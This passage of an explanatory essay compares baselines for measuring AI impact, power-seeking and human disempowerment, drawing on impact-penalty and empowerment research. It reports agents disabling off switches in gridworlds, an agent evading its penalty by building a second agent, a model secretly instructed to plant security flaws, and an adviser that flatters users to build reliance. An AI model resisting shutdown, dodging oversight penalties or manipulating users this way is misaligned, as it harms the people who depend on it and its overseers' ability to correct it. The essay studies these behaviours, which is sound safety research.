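Even after that decision, it may be hard to check what comparison an AI is making. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, prove that observers can't infer from an AI's behaviour alone how harmful it believes its decisions to be. They assume that the AI acts as if it had a causal model of the world and chose the best option according to that model. Different models can fit the same record of decisions and results but differ on what would otherwise have happened, so observers can only narrow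 down the AI's beliefs about harm.

### A default written into a contract

Someone who chooses the default after an action can pick one that makes the action look good. Chen (2026), in *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents*, addresses this by fixing the default in an insurance contract. Before a software agent sends a message, pays a bill or changes a database, it must pay a toll for the risk. The toll is calculated by comparing the action with a "minimal-authority safe default", the least committing action that preserves the same intention.

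The default is to save a draft instead of sending an email, draft a payment for approval instead of paying an invoice, and record a proposed deletion instead of deleting a database table. The agent's operator can't change these defaults after seeing the toll.

The toll is

c = ρ(loss after the action) − ρ(loss after the safe default),

where ρ measures risk and the agent behaves according to the same policy afterwards in both cases. If c is negative, the agent pays nothing and gets no credit.

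In the simplest case, ρ is the expected loss. Suppose an invoice for £2,000 has a 1% chance of being fraudulent, so paying it has an expected loss of £20. If the agent drafts the payment instead, a person will catch any fraud, but a 5% chance of a £100 late fee gives an expected loss of £5. The toll for paying at once is the difference, £15. If drafting were certain to incur the late fee, the toll would be zero, because drafting would have an expected loss of £100, which is more than the £20 for paying at once.

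The agent has a budget for tolls. If the estimated toll exceeds what is left, the software blocks the action, replaces it with the safe default or asks a human. Chen assumes that someone can estimate the losses from both options, using a simulator, a causal model or past records, and that the estimated tolls are at least as high as the true ones with a known probability. Chen guarantees only that the total toll then stays within the budget with that probability. Chen doesn't claim that the agent will produce better outcomes, and accepts that there are other ways to divide up the risk.

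The parties to the contract choose the norm, and they may choose a bad one. The safe default always has a toll of zero, so an agent incurs no toll for delaying an urgent warning to a patient by saving it as a draft. The scheme also covers only the kinds of external effect that the contract lists, and it works only for actions that can wait for approval, which a payment often can but a turn of the steering wheel can't.

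### The value of a world without the agent

Marklund and colleagues instead use a baseline to define when an agent's performance is catastrophic. Their baseline value is what the future would be worth, by the designer's preferences, if nobody deployed the agent. On the winding road, this might mean a human driver or a car left in the garage, but not a moving car with nobody steering. If the agent takes over from a human at speed, the baseline is that human continuing to drive.

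A result below the baseline may be no worse than a broken vase. To measure how bad it is, they add an "orthogonal value", which is what the future would be worth if it had nothing to do with what people want. They calculate it from the course of events that is simplest to describe among those independent of the designer's preferences. Their example is a player of the computer game *Minecraft* who has spent a long time building a city. A simple course of events might fill the world with random blocks, or with nothing but air. This would destroy the city without replacing it with something chosen because the player hates it.

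Let V be the value the agent achieves, V₀ the baseline value and V⊥ the orthogonal value. The result is catastrophic to degree η, a number from 0 to 1, if

V ≤ V₀ − η(V₀ − V⊥).

In their grid example, V⊥ is 0. The agent that destroyed almost half of the baseline value by freezing everything in its starting state would therefore be catastrophic to a degree of about 0.47.

The definition makes sense only if the baseline value is higher than the orthogonal value. Marklund and colleagues expect this in realistic cases, because people have already improved their surroundings and will probably continue to. They also assume that the designer could, given enough time, express her preferences as a reward. The values are averages over her uncertainty before she builds the agent, so they measure a way of designing agents rather than a single accident.

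Using no agent as the baseline has a clear advantage over using an arbitrary reference policy. If the reference policy is very good, an agent can do worse than it and still leave everyone better off than before. But because the no-agent baseline doesn't depend on how well the agent could have acted, an agent can exceed it while doing damage it could easily have avoided. A town with few drivers might be much better off with an AI driver that spills coffee and scrapes parked cars than with no AI. To hold the AI responsible for the scrapes, the town would have to compare it with a more careful driver.

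## Against what should an AI's own gain in power be measured?

A robot that copies the master key to a factory can do much more than before, even though it hasn't broken anything or hurt anyone. Comparing damage would not reveal this change, so some researchers measure an agent's impact by what it could do. This measure also needs a baseline.

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, introduced a method called attainable utility preservation, the source of the attainable utility measure. The designer gives the agent a task and a set of auxiliary goals, which the agent doesn't have to pursue. The penalty compares Q_i(s, a), the best score still attainable on goal i after action a, with the same score after a no-op, and adds up the differences:

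penalty(s, a) = sum over i of |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, no-op)|.

The agent then receives

task reward − λ · penalty / (sum over i of Q_i(s, no-op)),

where λ is a weight. The division keeps the result from depending on the units in which the designer scores the goals.

Suppose a robot has to deliver parts, and the auxiliary goals are making widgets and cleaning the floor. After a no-op it could score 10 on each auxiliary goal, so the divisor is 20. Let λ be 1. All the figures are invented.

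| Action | Task reward | Widget score | Cleaning score | Penalty | Total | Total if only losses count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carry the parts around the widget machine | 0.6 | 9 | 10 | 1 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Smash through the machine | 0.8 | 2 | 10 | 8 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Copy the master key and use the locked corridors | 1.0 | 16 | 14 | 10 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

With the full penalty, the robot goes around the machine, but it would copy the key if only losses counted. Because the formula adds up the size of each difference, a gain on one goal can't cancel a loss on another. An action that raised the widget score by 5 and lowered the cleaning score by 5 would have a penalty of 10.

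### Power the agent may never use

Dahl measured power over someone else, but this penalty concerns the agent's power to get things done, whether or not anyone is affected. Like Pettit's account of the kindly master, it counts abilities the agent never uses. But Pettit objects to the master's power itself, while this penalty applies only to changes in power, so an agent that starts out in control of an electricity grid is not penalized for keeping it.

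The auxiliary goals can be random because an action that changes the ability to achieve one goal tends to change the ability to achieve others. Breaking a machine hampers every goal that needs it, and getting a master key helps with most goals that require opening a locked door. If abilities were unrelated, a designer might have to generate an enormous number of random goals before one of them protected the right things. Turner and colleagues needed only five random goals in the box world.

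In the discussion of Vika's 2020 post, Turner distinguished two purposes for such penalties: stopping an advanced AI from seizing power, and preventing side effects such as broken vases. He considered the second hopeless without the first, at least for a superhuman agent. He also conceded that the method would miss a vase broken on the other side of the planet, because the breakage would hardly affect what the agent itself could achieve. The title of his 2022 thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, refers to the first purpose.

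### The off switch

Turner and colleagues penalize gains as well as losses, although we would usually be glad if an agent became better at helping us. They include gains because an agent that expects people to switch it off can do far more if it prevents this, and a penalty on losses alone would not apply to that gain. They count losses partly because an agent should accept being switched off without having a reason to switch itself off.

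Suppose the only auxiliary goal gives 1 point for each step the agent is on, and each later step counts for 0.996 times as much as the one before. An agent that stays on forever scores 1/(1 − 0.996) = 250, and one that is off scores 0. People will switch the agent off in two steps unless it disables the switch. If it disables the switch now, it can score 250. If it does nothing now, it can still disable the switch at the next step and score 249, so the penalty for disabling it now is only 1. With inaction rollouts, the agent that does nothing now keeps doing nothing until it has been shut down, so it scores 0 and the penalty is 250.

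Turner and colleagues built a small world to test this. The agent earns a reward for reaching a goal square, but the run ends before it can get there unless it disables the off switch. The right behaviour is therefore to leave the switch alone and fail the task. Krakovna and colleagues used the same world to test relative reachability and attainable utility. The table combines the two studies.

| Baseline | What the penalty counts | Krakovna and colleagues | Turner and colleagues |
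|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | Losses only | Left the switch alone | Not tested |
| Starting state | Any difference | Left the switch alone | Disabled it |
| Initial inaction | Losses only | Disabled it | Disabled it |
| Initial inaction | Any difference | Left the switch alone | Left the switch alone |
| Stepwise inaction with rollouts | Losses only | Not tested | Disabled it |
| Stepwise inaction with rollouts | Any difference | Not tested | Left the switch alone |

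The initial inaction baseline compares the agent with one that did nothing, was switched off and can no longer act. An agent that disables the switch is better able to pursue every goal than one that was switched off, so a penalty that counts only losses is zero. Both studies found this, which makes it the firmest result in the table, though it depends on how the simulation represents a shutdown. Krakovna and colleagues note that it doesn't hold in another test world, where an interrupted agent gets stuck and the run continues. They also warn that penalizing every difference from the baseline can discourage an agent from making improvements people want.

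The two studies' results for the starting-state baseline differ. Krakovna and colleagues suggest that their agents left the switch alone because disabling it is irreversible. In the other study, the agent left it alone only when the penalty weight λ was above 1. At such weights, the penalty for finishing the task exceeds the reward, because finishing ends the run and with it the agent's ability to pursue any auxiliary goal. An agent with no incentive to finish has no reason to disable the switch, so we learn little from its leaving the switch alone. Krakovna's team tuned the weight separately for each penalty, which may explain part of the difference.

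### Comparing with the present

The same figures show why Turner thought Shimi's current-state baseline would lead an agent to resist being switched off. A running agent's score for staying on falls from 250 to 0 if it lets people switch it off but stays at 250 if it disables the switch, so the agent is penalized only for accepting shutdown. Shimi had expected the reverse, because letting people switch the agent off seemed to have the least impact, but the current state includes the agent's ability to resist.

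The no-op baseline avoids this only if the forecast includes the shutdown. If there is a 10% chance that people will switch the agent off during the rollout, disabling the switch raises its expected score from 225 to 250, and the penalty is 25. If nobody is likely to use the switch until after the rollout ends, the penalty is close to zero. An agent that plans beyond the end of the rollout could therefore disable the switch with almost no penalty, long before anyone thinks of using it.

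One way around this is to protect the off switch separately. Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* sets out a design for agents that let people correct them or switch them off. Its five components include a version of attainable utility preservation and, as two separate components, deferring to people and preserving their access to the switch.

### A second agent

Armstrong objected that an agent could get around the penalty by building another agent. The penalty depends on what the first agent could achieve, so the second agent only has to keep the first agent's scores steady.

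In the factory, the robot might build a second robot with the same task and no penalty. It programs the second robot so that, if the first ever tries to make widgets or clean the floor, the second will help or hinder it just enough to keep both scores at 10. The second robot then copies the master key. Together the two robots have become much more powerful, but both scores are still 10.

Under the stepwise inaction baseline, the first robot can be penalized only for building the second. Once the second robot is running, the first can do nothing from then on. Its action then always matches the baseline, so its penalty is zero whatever the second robot does. The initial inaction baseline is harder to evade, because it keeps comparing the world with one in which nobody built a second robot. Armstrong concluded that it still mostly fails to stop the pair from gaining power, although it does stop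 the first robot from giving up its own abilities. A penalty on losses, combined with initial inaction, therefore holds up best against his objection, but agents using that combination disabled the off switch in both studies.

The designer could count the second agent's power too, but would then have to define a second agent. If the robot sets a boulder rolling towards a door, it makes little sense to ask what the boulder could have achieved had it wanted something else, yet a machine with a fixed program may be no freer than the boulder. Counting everyone's power would avoid the need for this definition, but it would give the robot a reason to stop people from becoming more capable.

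Turner accepted that an agent can make its measured power diverge from its real power, and regarded this as the main open problem for the approach. He partly addressed it by replacing the auxiliary goals with the agent's own task and penalizing only increases in the agent's ability to do that task. If the agent built a second robot to hold this ability fixed, the robot would also prevent the agent from doing its task any better, so the agent would have little reason to build it. Critics replied that such an agent might do nothing if the penalty were weighted heavily and pursue its task without restraint if it were weighted lightly. The change also removes much of the protection against side effects, since a robot can often break a vase without becoming any better at delivering parts.

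### A larger world

The first experiments used worlds with a few dozen states. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) applied the method to SafeLife, a set of games with billions of states. In SafeLife, cells on a grid live or die according to how many living neighbours they have. The agent earns rewards for making grey cells or removing red ones, and can destroy fragile green patterns in the process.

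The agent first moved at random for 100,000 steps, and a neural network learned to compress what the agent saw into a single number. Increasing that number became the only auxiliary goal, because random goals over so many states would have been too hard to learn. The agent spent a million steps learning how to increase the number, and then trained on its task with the penalty.

The table compares the results with those of an agent trained by the same algorithm without a penalty.

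| Task | Reward | Side effects |
|---|---|---|
| Make grey cells | Higher | 28% as many |
| Make grey cells among more green ones | Lower | 63% as many |
| Make grey cells while new yellow cells appear at random | 11% higher | 39% as many |
| Remove red cells | About the same | About 75% as many |

Turner and colleagues also tried penalizing every cell that differed from its starting state. In the three tasks where nothing changed by itself, this prevented side effects well, but the agent earned less reward. In the task with new yellow cells, the agent wandered and usually earned no reward. This fits the case against the starting-state baseline, although the penalty also used a cruder deviation measure.

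Surprisingly, one goal was enough. More surprisingly, four or eight worked worse, and the team could not explain why. None of these games has an off switch or lets the agent build another agent. The results therefore support the method for preventing side effects, but provide little evidence about whether it would restrain an agent from gaining power.

### Adjusting the weight as the agent works

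When the SafeLife team raised the weight too far, the agent stopped moving. Overman and Bayati, in their May 2026 paper, adjust the weight during use. They also replace the auxiliary goals with overseers, which can be any source of numerical scores, such as smaller AI models. If q_i is the score from overseer i and a₀ is a cautious reference action, the agent chooses the action with the highest value of

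U(s, a) − λ · (sum over i of |q_i(s, a) − q_i(s, a₀)|),

where U is its own estimate of how useful the action is. After each action, someone reports whether it did harm, and the weight changes by

η · (harm − α).

Here harm is 1 or 0 in the simplest case, α is the rate of harm the user will tolerate, and η sets the size of the adjustment. With α at 0.05 and η at 0.3, a harmful action raises the weight by 0.285 and a harmless one lowers it by 0.015. Nineteen harmless actions therefore cancel one harmful action, so the weight can settle only if about one action in 20 does harm.

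The resulting guarantee is that after n actions the average harm is at most

α + ((λ* − λ₀)/η + 1)/n,

where λ₀ is the initial weight and λ* is a weight high enough to make the agent always choose the reference action. If λ₀ is 0 and λ* is 3, the limit is 8.7% after 300 actions and 5.1% after 11,000. The guarantee holds even if an adversary chooses the situations. But it assumes that the reference action never does harm, and that the overseers' scores distinguish every other action from it at least slightly.

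In the main experiment, Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote three fixes for each of 300 real software problems. For about half of the problems, the most thorough fix came from a model secretly instructed to insert a security flaw. Ten copies of a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, reviewed each fix. The reference action was to use the fix that took the least work, which never contained a planted flaw.

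| Rule for choosing a fix | Fixes with a planted flaw | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Always the reference | 0% | 12.0% |
| Target of 5% | 5.0% | 14.3% |
| Target of 20% | 17.0% | 17.7% |
| Always the most thorough | 55.0% | 29.0% |

The method met its targets closely, but safety limited the agent's gains. At the 5% target, the agent solved only seven more problems in 300 than it would have by always using the reference. It also learned after every choice whether the fix had contained a flaw, which a real company would often discover much later or never. Overman and Bayati acknowledge this, and add that a limit on the average rate of harm is not well suited to very rare catastrophes.

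With a target of 10%, the rate of planted flaws stayed between 9.8% and 11.1% across four ways of choosing the reference action. The baseline could still matter, because the weight adjusts until the rate meets the target, and a poor reference may instead reduce the number of problems solved. The paper reports only the rate of flaws for this comparison, not the number of problems solved.

The second experiment used text adventure games with no option to do nothing. Its baseline was moralized: the available action that an AI model judged to involve the fewest ethical violations, such as lying or stealing. In one game, a target of 15% reduced the violation rate from 21.5% to 12.7% without reducing the agent's reward. In another, a target of 10% reduced the rate from 30% to 8.2%, but the agent lost about a quarter of its reward.

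With these overseers, the penalty measures how differently the reviewers judge two actions, instead of what the agent could do. A reviewer could mark down a fix that launches a second agent, which the original penalty might miss. But each reviewer in the software experiment saw only the problem, the fix and four random files from the project, and would have had to work out the fix's purpose from those.

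## Against what should people's loss of power to an AI be measured?

A penalty on changes in an AI's own power, such as attainable utility preservation, could miss another person's loss of power. For example, an assistant that pushes a box in front of someone's door may be no more capable than before. Yang and colleagues measure the other person's loss directly, in a setting where an AI assistant helps one user in a space shared with a bystander who never asked for the assistant.

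*Empowerment* measures how much a person's actions influence later states of the world. It is the number of bits by which knowing the person's action reduces uncertainty about the later state. If a bystander has four equally likely moves that lead to four different places, her empowerment is 2 bits. If she ends up in the same place whatever she does, it is 0. It would also be 0 if the assistant carried her through all four places on its own schedule, because her moves would not affect where she was.

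The bystander's loss is then

D = J(reference policy) − J(trained assistant),

where J is her empowerment added up over a run, with later steps counting slightly less. The assistant disempowers her if D is positive.

To see how often this happens, Yang and colleagues simulated worlds on a 5-by-5 grid with walls and movable boxes. The user and the bystander each walk to a goal square, and a new goal appears when they reach it. They trained some assistants by trial and error to increase the user's empowerment and others to help with the user's inferred goal. The assistants' rewards did not depend on what happened to the bystander. The table shows how often the bystander lost empowerment in 100 random layouts for each type of assistant.

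| What the assistant can do | Trained to empower the user | Trained to help with the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box from anywhere | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander for three steps | 27% | 96% |

The last row shows that the assistant's objective can matter more than its abilities. Yang and colleagues suggest that the goal-directed assistant treats the bystander's movements as interference and freezes her to prevent it. The other assistant already expects her to move at random, so it has less to gain from freezing her.

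These rates don't measure how common the problem is in ordinary rooms, because the program that generates the layouts puts boxes next to the user so that there is something to help with. The rates also depend on the reference policy.

### A random assistant or an idle one

The only reference policy in these experiments is an assistant that chooses its actions at random. Yang and colleagues label it "no assistance", although it still moves boxes. In one of their layouts, the bystander starts boxed into a corner, and the trained assistant leaves her there because freeing her would never help the user. Unlike an idle assistant, a random one would sometimes move the box by accident.

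Suppose the bystander has 2 bits of empowerment when she is free and 0 when she is boxed in. The table gives invented averages for that layout and for a second one where she starts in the open. In the second layout, the random assistant often leaves boxes in her way, and the trained assistant does so a little less often.

| Where the bystander starts | Trained | Random | Idle | Loss compared with random | Loss compared with idle |
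|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boxed into a corner | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| In the open | 1.2 | 1 | 2 | −0.2 | 0.8 |

The two reference policies give opposite results in both layouts. With a random reference, the trained assistant counts as disempowering a bystander it never touched and slightly empowering one it keeps blocking. We therefore can't tell whether an idle reference would raise or lower the published rates. Removing the assistant from the reference case could change them again, since even an idle assistant can be in the way.

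The program also estimates empowerment in a way that does not match the definition. The definition has the assistant follow its own policy while the bystander's actions take effect, but in the published algorithm the bystander makes one move, everyone else acts at random, and the program records where she is after three steps. The estimate therefore reflects where the assistant has already put the boxes, but not what it would do next. If the assistant were waiting to block whichever exit she chose, the estimate would not show this until the assistant moved.

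Yang and colleagues also tried rewarding the assistant for the bystander's empowerment as well as the user's, which requires no reference policy. They tested this in 106 further layouts where the original assistant had disempowered the bystander. Her empowerment rose in 52% of them and did not change significantly in the rest, but the user reached fewer goals.

### What people would have come to like

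Researchers who study recommender systems, the programs that choose which videos or posts people see, also use random behaviour by the system as a stand-in for its absence. A system that maximises long-term engagement has an incentive to make people's tastes easier to satisfy. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) proposes comparing the resulting preferences with "safe shifts", and notes that researchers studying side effects face the same choice of baseline.

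One of their baselines is the person's initial preferences. They call this "very crude", because people's tastes change anyway and a system that relied on it alone would try to keep them fixed. The other baseline is how the person's preferences would have shifted naturally. Ideally, this would be based on the choices of someone who could see and consider everything available. Since nobody can do that, they use the preferences the person would develop with a recommender that picks items at random.

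They score each item a person chooses by how much the person would value it under three sets of preferences: current, initial and natural. If a recommender turns a fan of cookery videos into a fan of conspiracy videos, the conspiracy videos that person chooses will score well under their current preferences and badly under the other two sets. The table shows the average total scores for simulated users.

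| Recommender | Current preferences | Initial preferences | Natural preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximises immediate engagement | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Maximises long-term engagement | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-term, trained on all three scores | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The last recommender predictably did well on the scores it was trained to increase. The drop in engagement under current preferences, about 30% compared with the other long-term recommender, is more informative. Carroll and colleagues designed the simulation so that a long-term recommender would manipulate its users, so the results don't show how often real ones do.

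A random recommender is a more natural substitute for having no recommender than a random box-mover is for having no box-mover, because a recommender that did nothing would show an empty page. But random recommendations still influence people, who might otherwise ask their friends what to watch, or read a book. And a company that applied the method to its existing customers would start from tastes that its earlier recommenders had shaped.

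### An adviser that people can ignore

An AI that only gives advice seems to leave people's power intact, because they can always ignore it. Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, argues that this is true of a single exchange but not of a long relationship. He assumes that a person follows the advice a fraction ε of the time and otherwise does what they would have done anyway. The advice can change that fraction:

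ε_(t+1) = (1 − δ)ε_t + η(1 − ε_t).

Here η is how strongly a message builds reliance, and δ is how quickly reliance fades. If η is 0.1 and δ is 0, reliance rises from 0 to 0.1 and then to 0.19. Each step is smaller than the last because less independence is left to lose. If δ is 0.05 instead, reliance levels off at two thirds.

Oberman defines power differently for an adviser and the person it advises. The adviser's power is the furthest it could move events from the person's default course, which is what they would do without the adviser. He presents this as a formal version of Dahl's definition. The person's power is the best result they can guarantee whatever the adviser says. Because he wants to capture domination, Oberman assumes the worst possible advice here, even from an adviser that has always been helpful.

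In his example, a person chooses each round between a hard task they value at 1 and an easy one they value at 0. Alone, they always choose the hard task. If they follow advice 30% of the time, the worst adviser would recommend the easy task every time, so they can guarantee only 0.7 per round. An adviser that always recommended the hard task would leave them with 1 per round, but they could still guarantee only 0.7.

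The loss index compares the person's original prospects with their present ones:

loss = V_alone(at the start) − expected V(now),

where V(now) is how well they can expect to do given their reliance and the adviser's actual messages. Oberman shows that this equals the damage already done to their situation, plus the fall in what they can guarantee, minus a credit for advice that is better than the worst case. With the kind adviser, the guarantee has fallen by 0.3 per round and the credit is also 0.3, so the index is zero. Someone who reports only the index will therefore miss the loss of control.

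### Fifteen rounds or sixteen

An adviser can build reliance even if power isn't its goal. Suppose its reward is the user's approval, and the user approves of the same answer more when they rely on the adviser more. In one of Oberman's examples, a flattering message lowers approval by 0.1 now but raises reliance by 0.01. This adds 0.01 to the adviser's reward in every later round, and each round counts for 0.95 as much as the one before.

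In a session of 15 rounds, the adviser gains 0.01 × (0.95 + 0.95² + … + 0.95¹⁴), or about 0.097, in later rounds from a flattering first message, which is less than it loses by sending it. A sixteenth round raises the gain to about 0.102, which is more than the loss. The best adviser therefore never builds reliance in sessions of 15 rounds but does in sessions of 16.

The harm at that point is tiny, because only the first message is worth sending and reliance reaches just 1%. But if the relationship never ends and reliance doesn't fade, the same formulas imply that the adviser will keep flattering for 64 rounds, until the person follows its advice about 47% of the time. Erasing the effects of past sessions every 15 rounds would remove the incentive. A fixed cap on ε would instead limit how much of the guarantee the person could lose. Neither would undo the consequences of advice already taken,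 such as selling a house.

### A baseline that stays still while skills decay

Oberman acknowledges that his index always compares people with their original unassisted selves, although their ability to act alone declines with disuse. The model has no variable for this decline, so someone who ignores the AI's advice still performs as well as they did on the first day.

Suppose the person in the example is so out of practice that they complete the hard task only 60% of the time when they try it alone. They still follow advice 30% of the time, and we assume the worst adviser. The model implies they can guarantee 0.7, but the true figure is 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42. The size of the loss then depends on whether we also update the baseline.

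| Calculation | Baseline | Guaranteed now | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model, which ignores lost skill | 1 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Original baseline, present skill | 1 | 0.42 | 0.58 |
| Present skill on both sides | 0.6 | 0.42 | 0.18 |

If we update both the baseline and the person's present skill to reflect the decline, the loss looks smaller than if we ignore the decline, because the lost skill lowers the standard of comparison. The fixed baseline is therefore the better choice here. The problem is that the model also holds the person's present skill fixed. Resetting reliance to zero would not solve this, because the person could then guarantee only 0.6. Oberman likewise says that his safeguards restore independence from the adviser but not forgotten skills.

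In his opening example of this kind of decline, a driver starts by checking an assistant's directions, and a year later follows them turn by turn and can't work out the route alone. But *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) uses satellite navigation as an example of a lost skill that doesn't have to disempower anyone. A sailor who forgets how to navigate by the stars but has GPS can still go where he wants.

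A study of 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude defines people as disempowered in a situation to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically their own, or their actions don't fit their values. For example, some users sent messages that the AI had drafted and later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". Under this definition, losing a skill matters only if the person needs it to form accurate beliefs, make authentic value judgements or act on their values. Severe potential to distort someone's view of reality was the most common severe type, found in fewer than one in a thousand conversations.

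The two accounts differ about the sailor because they are based on different questions. Sharma and colleagues ask whether he is acting on his own values with a true picture of the world, which he is when his GPS works. Oberman asks what he could still secure if the directions started to work against him. Oberman's question is urgent if one company provides the GPS signals and can change its terms at any time, but it may not be if several independent systems provide them.

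### Counting what people can do

Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, measure a level of power rather than a loss. They consider every goal a person might have, and estimate the probability V(g) that the person would attain goal g if they wanted to. With the setting they used in their experiments, the person's power in bits is

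W = log₂(sum over g of V(g)²).

Someone who can choose between two certain outcomes has log₂(1 + 1) = 1 bit. Someone who can only choose between two coin tosses, with four possible outcomes between them, has log₂(4 × 0.5²) = 0 bits, because squaring the probabilities makes reliable options count for more. Yang and colleagues' measure would give 1 bit in both cases, because the choice gives the same amount of information about the result in each.

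A robot with this objective favours actions that leave people with more power. It compares its options with one another, so subtracting the same baseline from all of them would not change their ranking. It would have a reason to free the boxed-in bystander, whatever an idle assistant would have done. In one test, a locked door separated a person from the rest of a small grid. The robot did not know where the person wanted to go, but in all five training runs it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and get out of the way.

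But what people could do without the robot still affects its behaviour. In one of Heitzig and Potham's examples, a person can effectively attain 100 goals with the robot's help. At each step, the robot estimates a 1% chance that the person will press a working pause button and a 0.1% chance that they will press a working destroy button. It leaves the destroy button working only if the person could attain at least about 92 goals alone. Someone who could attain 95 would keep a working button. If years of relying on the robot reduced that number to 50, the robot would disable the button, because destroying the robot would now disempower the person too much.

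The same concern extends to pausing in Heitzig and Potham's *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026), where the robot usually lets people pause it, but not if they rely on it too much. Heitzig and Potham also mention using the measure as a limit, so that human power never falls below its starting level. This would bring back the starting-state baseline, and they warn that the limit might be impossible to meet.

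To discourage dependence, both papers suggest making the robot plan as if it might fail or turn against people. A robot that expects it may stop working has a reason to teach people to manage without it. The world without the AI is then a possible future to prepare for, rather than the standard for judging people's present power.

### Taking the AI away afterwards

Once people have organised their lives around an AI, "without the AI" can refer to at least three situations. Suppose a courier has used a navigation app for five years, and we measure how many of a city's 100 districts she can deliver to on time. With the app, the number is now 82 (all figures are invented).

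| Baseline | Districts | Effect of the app |
|---|---|---|
| The courier before she had the app | 80 | 2 more |
| The courier today if the app stopped working | 50 | 32 more |
| Similar couriers who never had it | 88 | 6 fewer |

The courier as she was before the app is the easiest baseline to measure, if somebody kept records. But over five years she would have learned short cuts anyway, and the city would have built new roads. Using this baseline, like any starting-state baseline, means counting all those changes as effects of the app. It also can't be used for people who grew up with the technology, because they never managed without it.

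The more the app has eroded her skill, the better it looks against the second baseline. If she could manage only 20 districts without it, its apparent benefit would rise from 32 districts to 62, although she would deliver to no more places than before. The slave-owner's daily beatings made his offer look better in the same way. Even so, this baseline is the right one for deciding whether to switch the app off tomorrow. It also shows how much the company could demand for keeping it on.

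We would still have to specify how the app disappears. If it fails only for her, she competes with couriers who still have it. If it fails for everyone, her rivals have as much trouble finding their way as she does, but the city may have taken down its street signs because nobody was reading them. With a year's notice, she might relearn the streets and the city might put the signs back, so a sudden failure and a planned withdrawal could give very different figures.

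The similar couriers come closest to showing what five years with the app have done to her. Combining their figure with the second baseline separates two effects:

82 − 88 = (82 − 50) + (50 − 88), or −6 = 32 − 38.

With the app she can do 32 more districts than she can now do alone, but she can do 38 fewer alone than if she had never used it. Whether she has lost power overall depends partly on how secure her access to the app is. If she can count on it, she has lost 6 districts. If the company can cut her off whenever it likes, she can be sure of only 50.

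Finding similar couriers is hard because people who refuse an app may differ from those who adopt it. If employers start to expect app users, the app may also harm those without it. Comparing whole cities, as Crenson did with Gary and East Chicago, would reduce this second problem, but only while some cities still don't have the app. A company or government that wanted to use this baseline would therefore have to plan for it before the app spread, by testing people's unaided skills and introducing the app in randomly chosen cities first.
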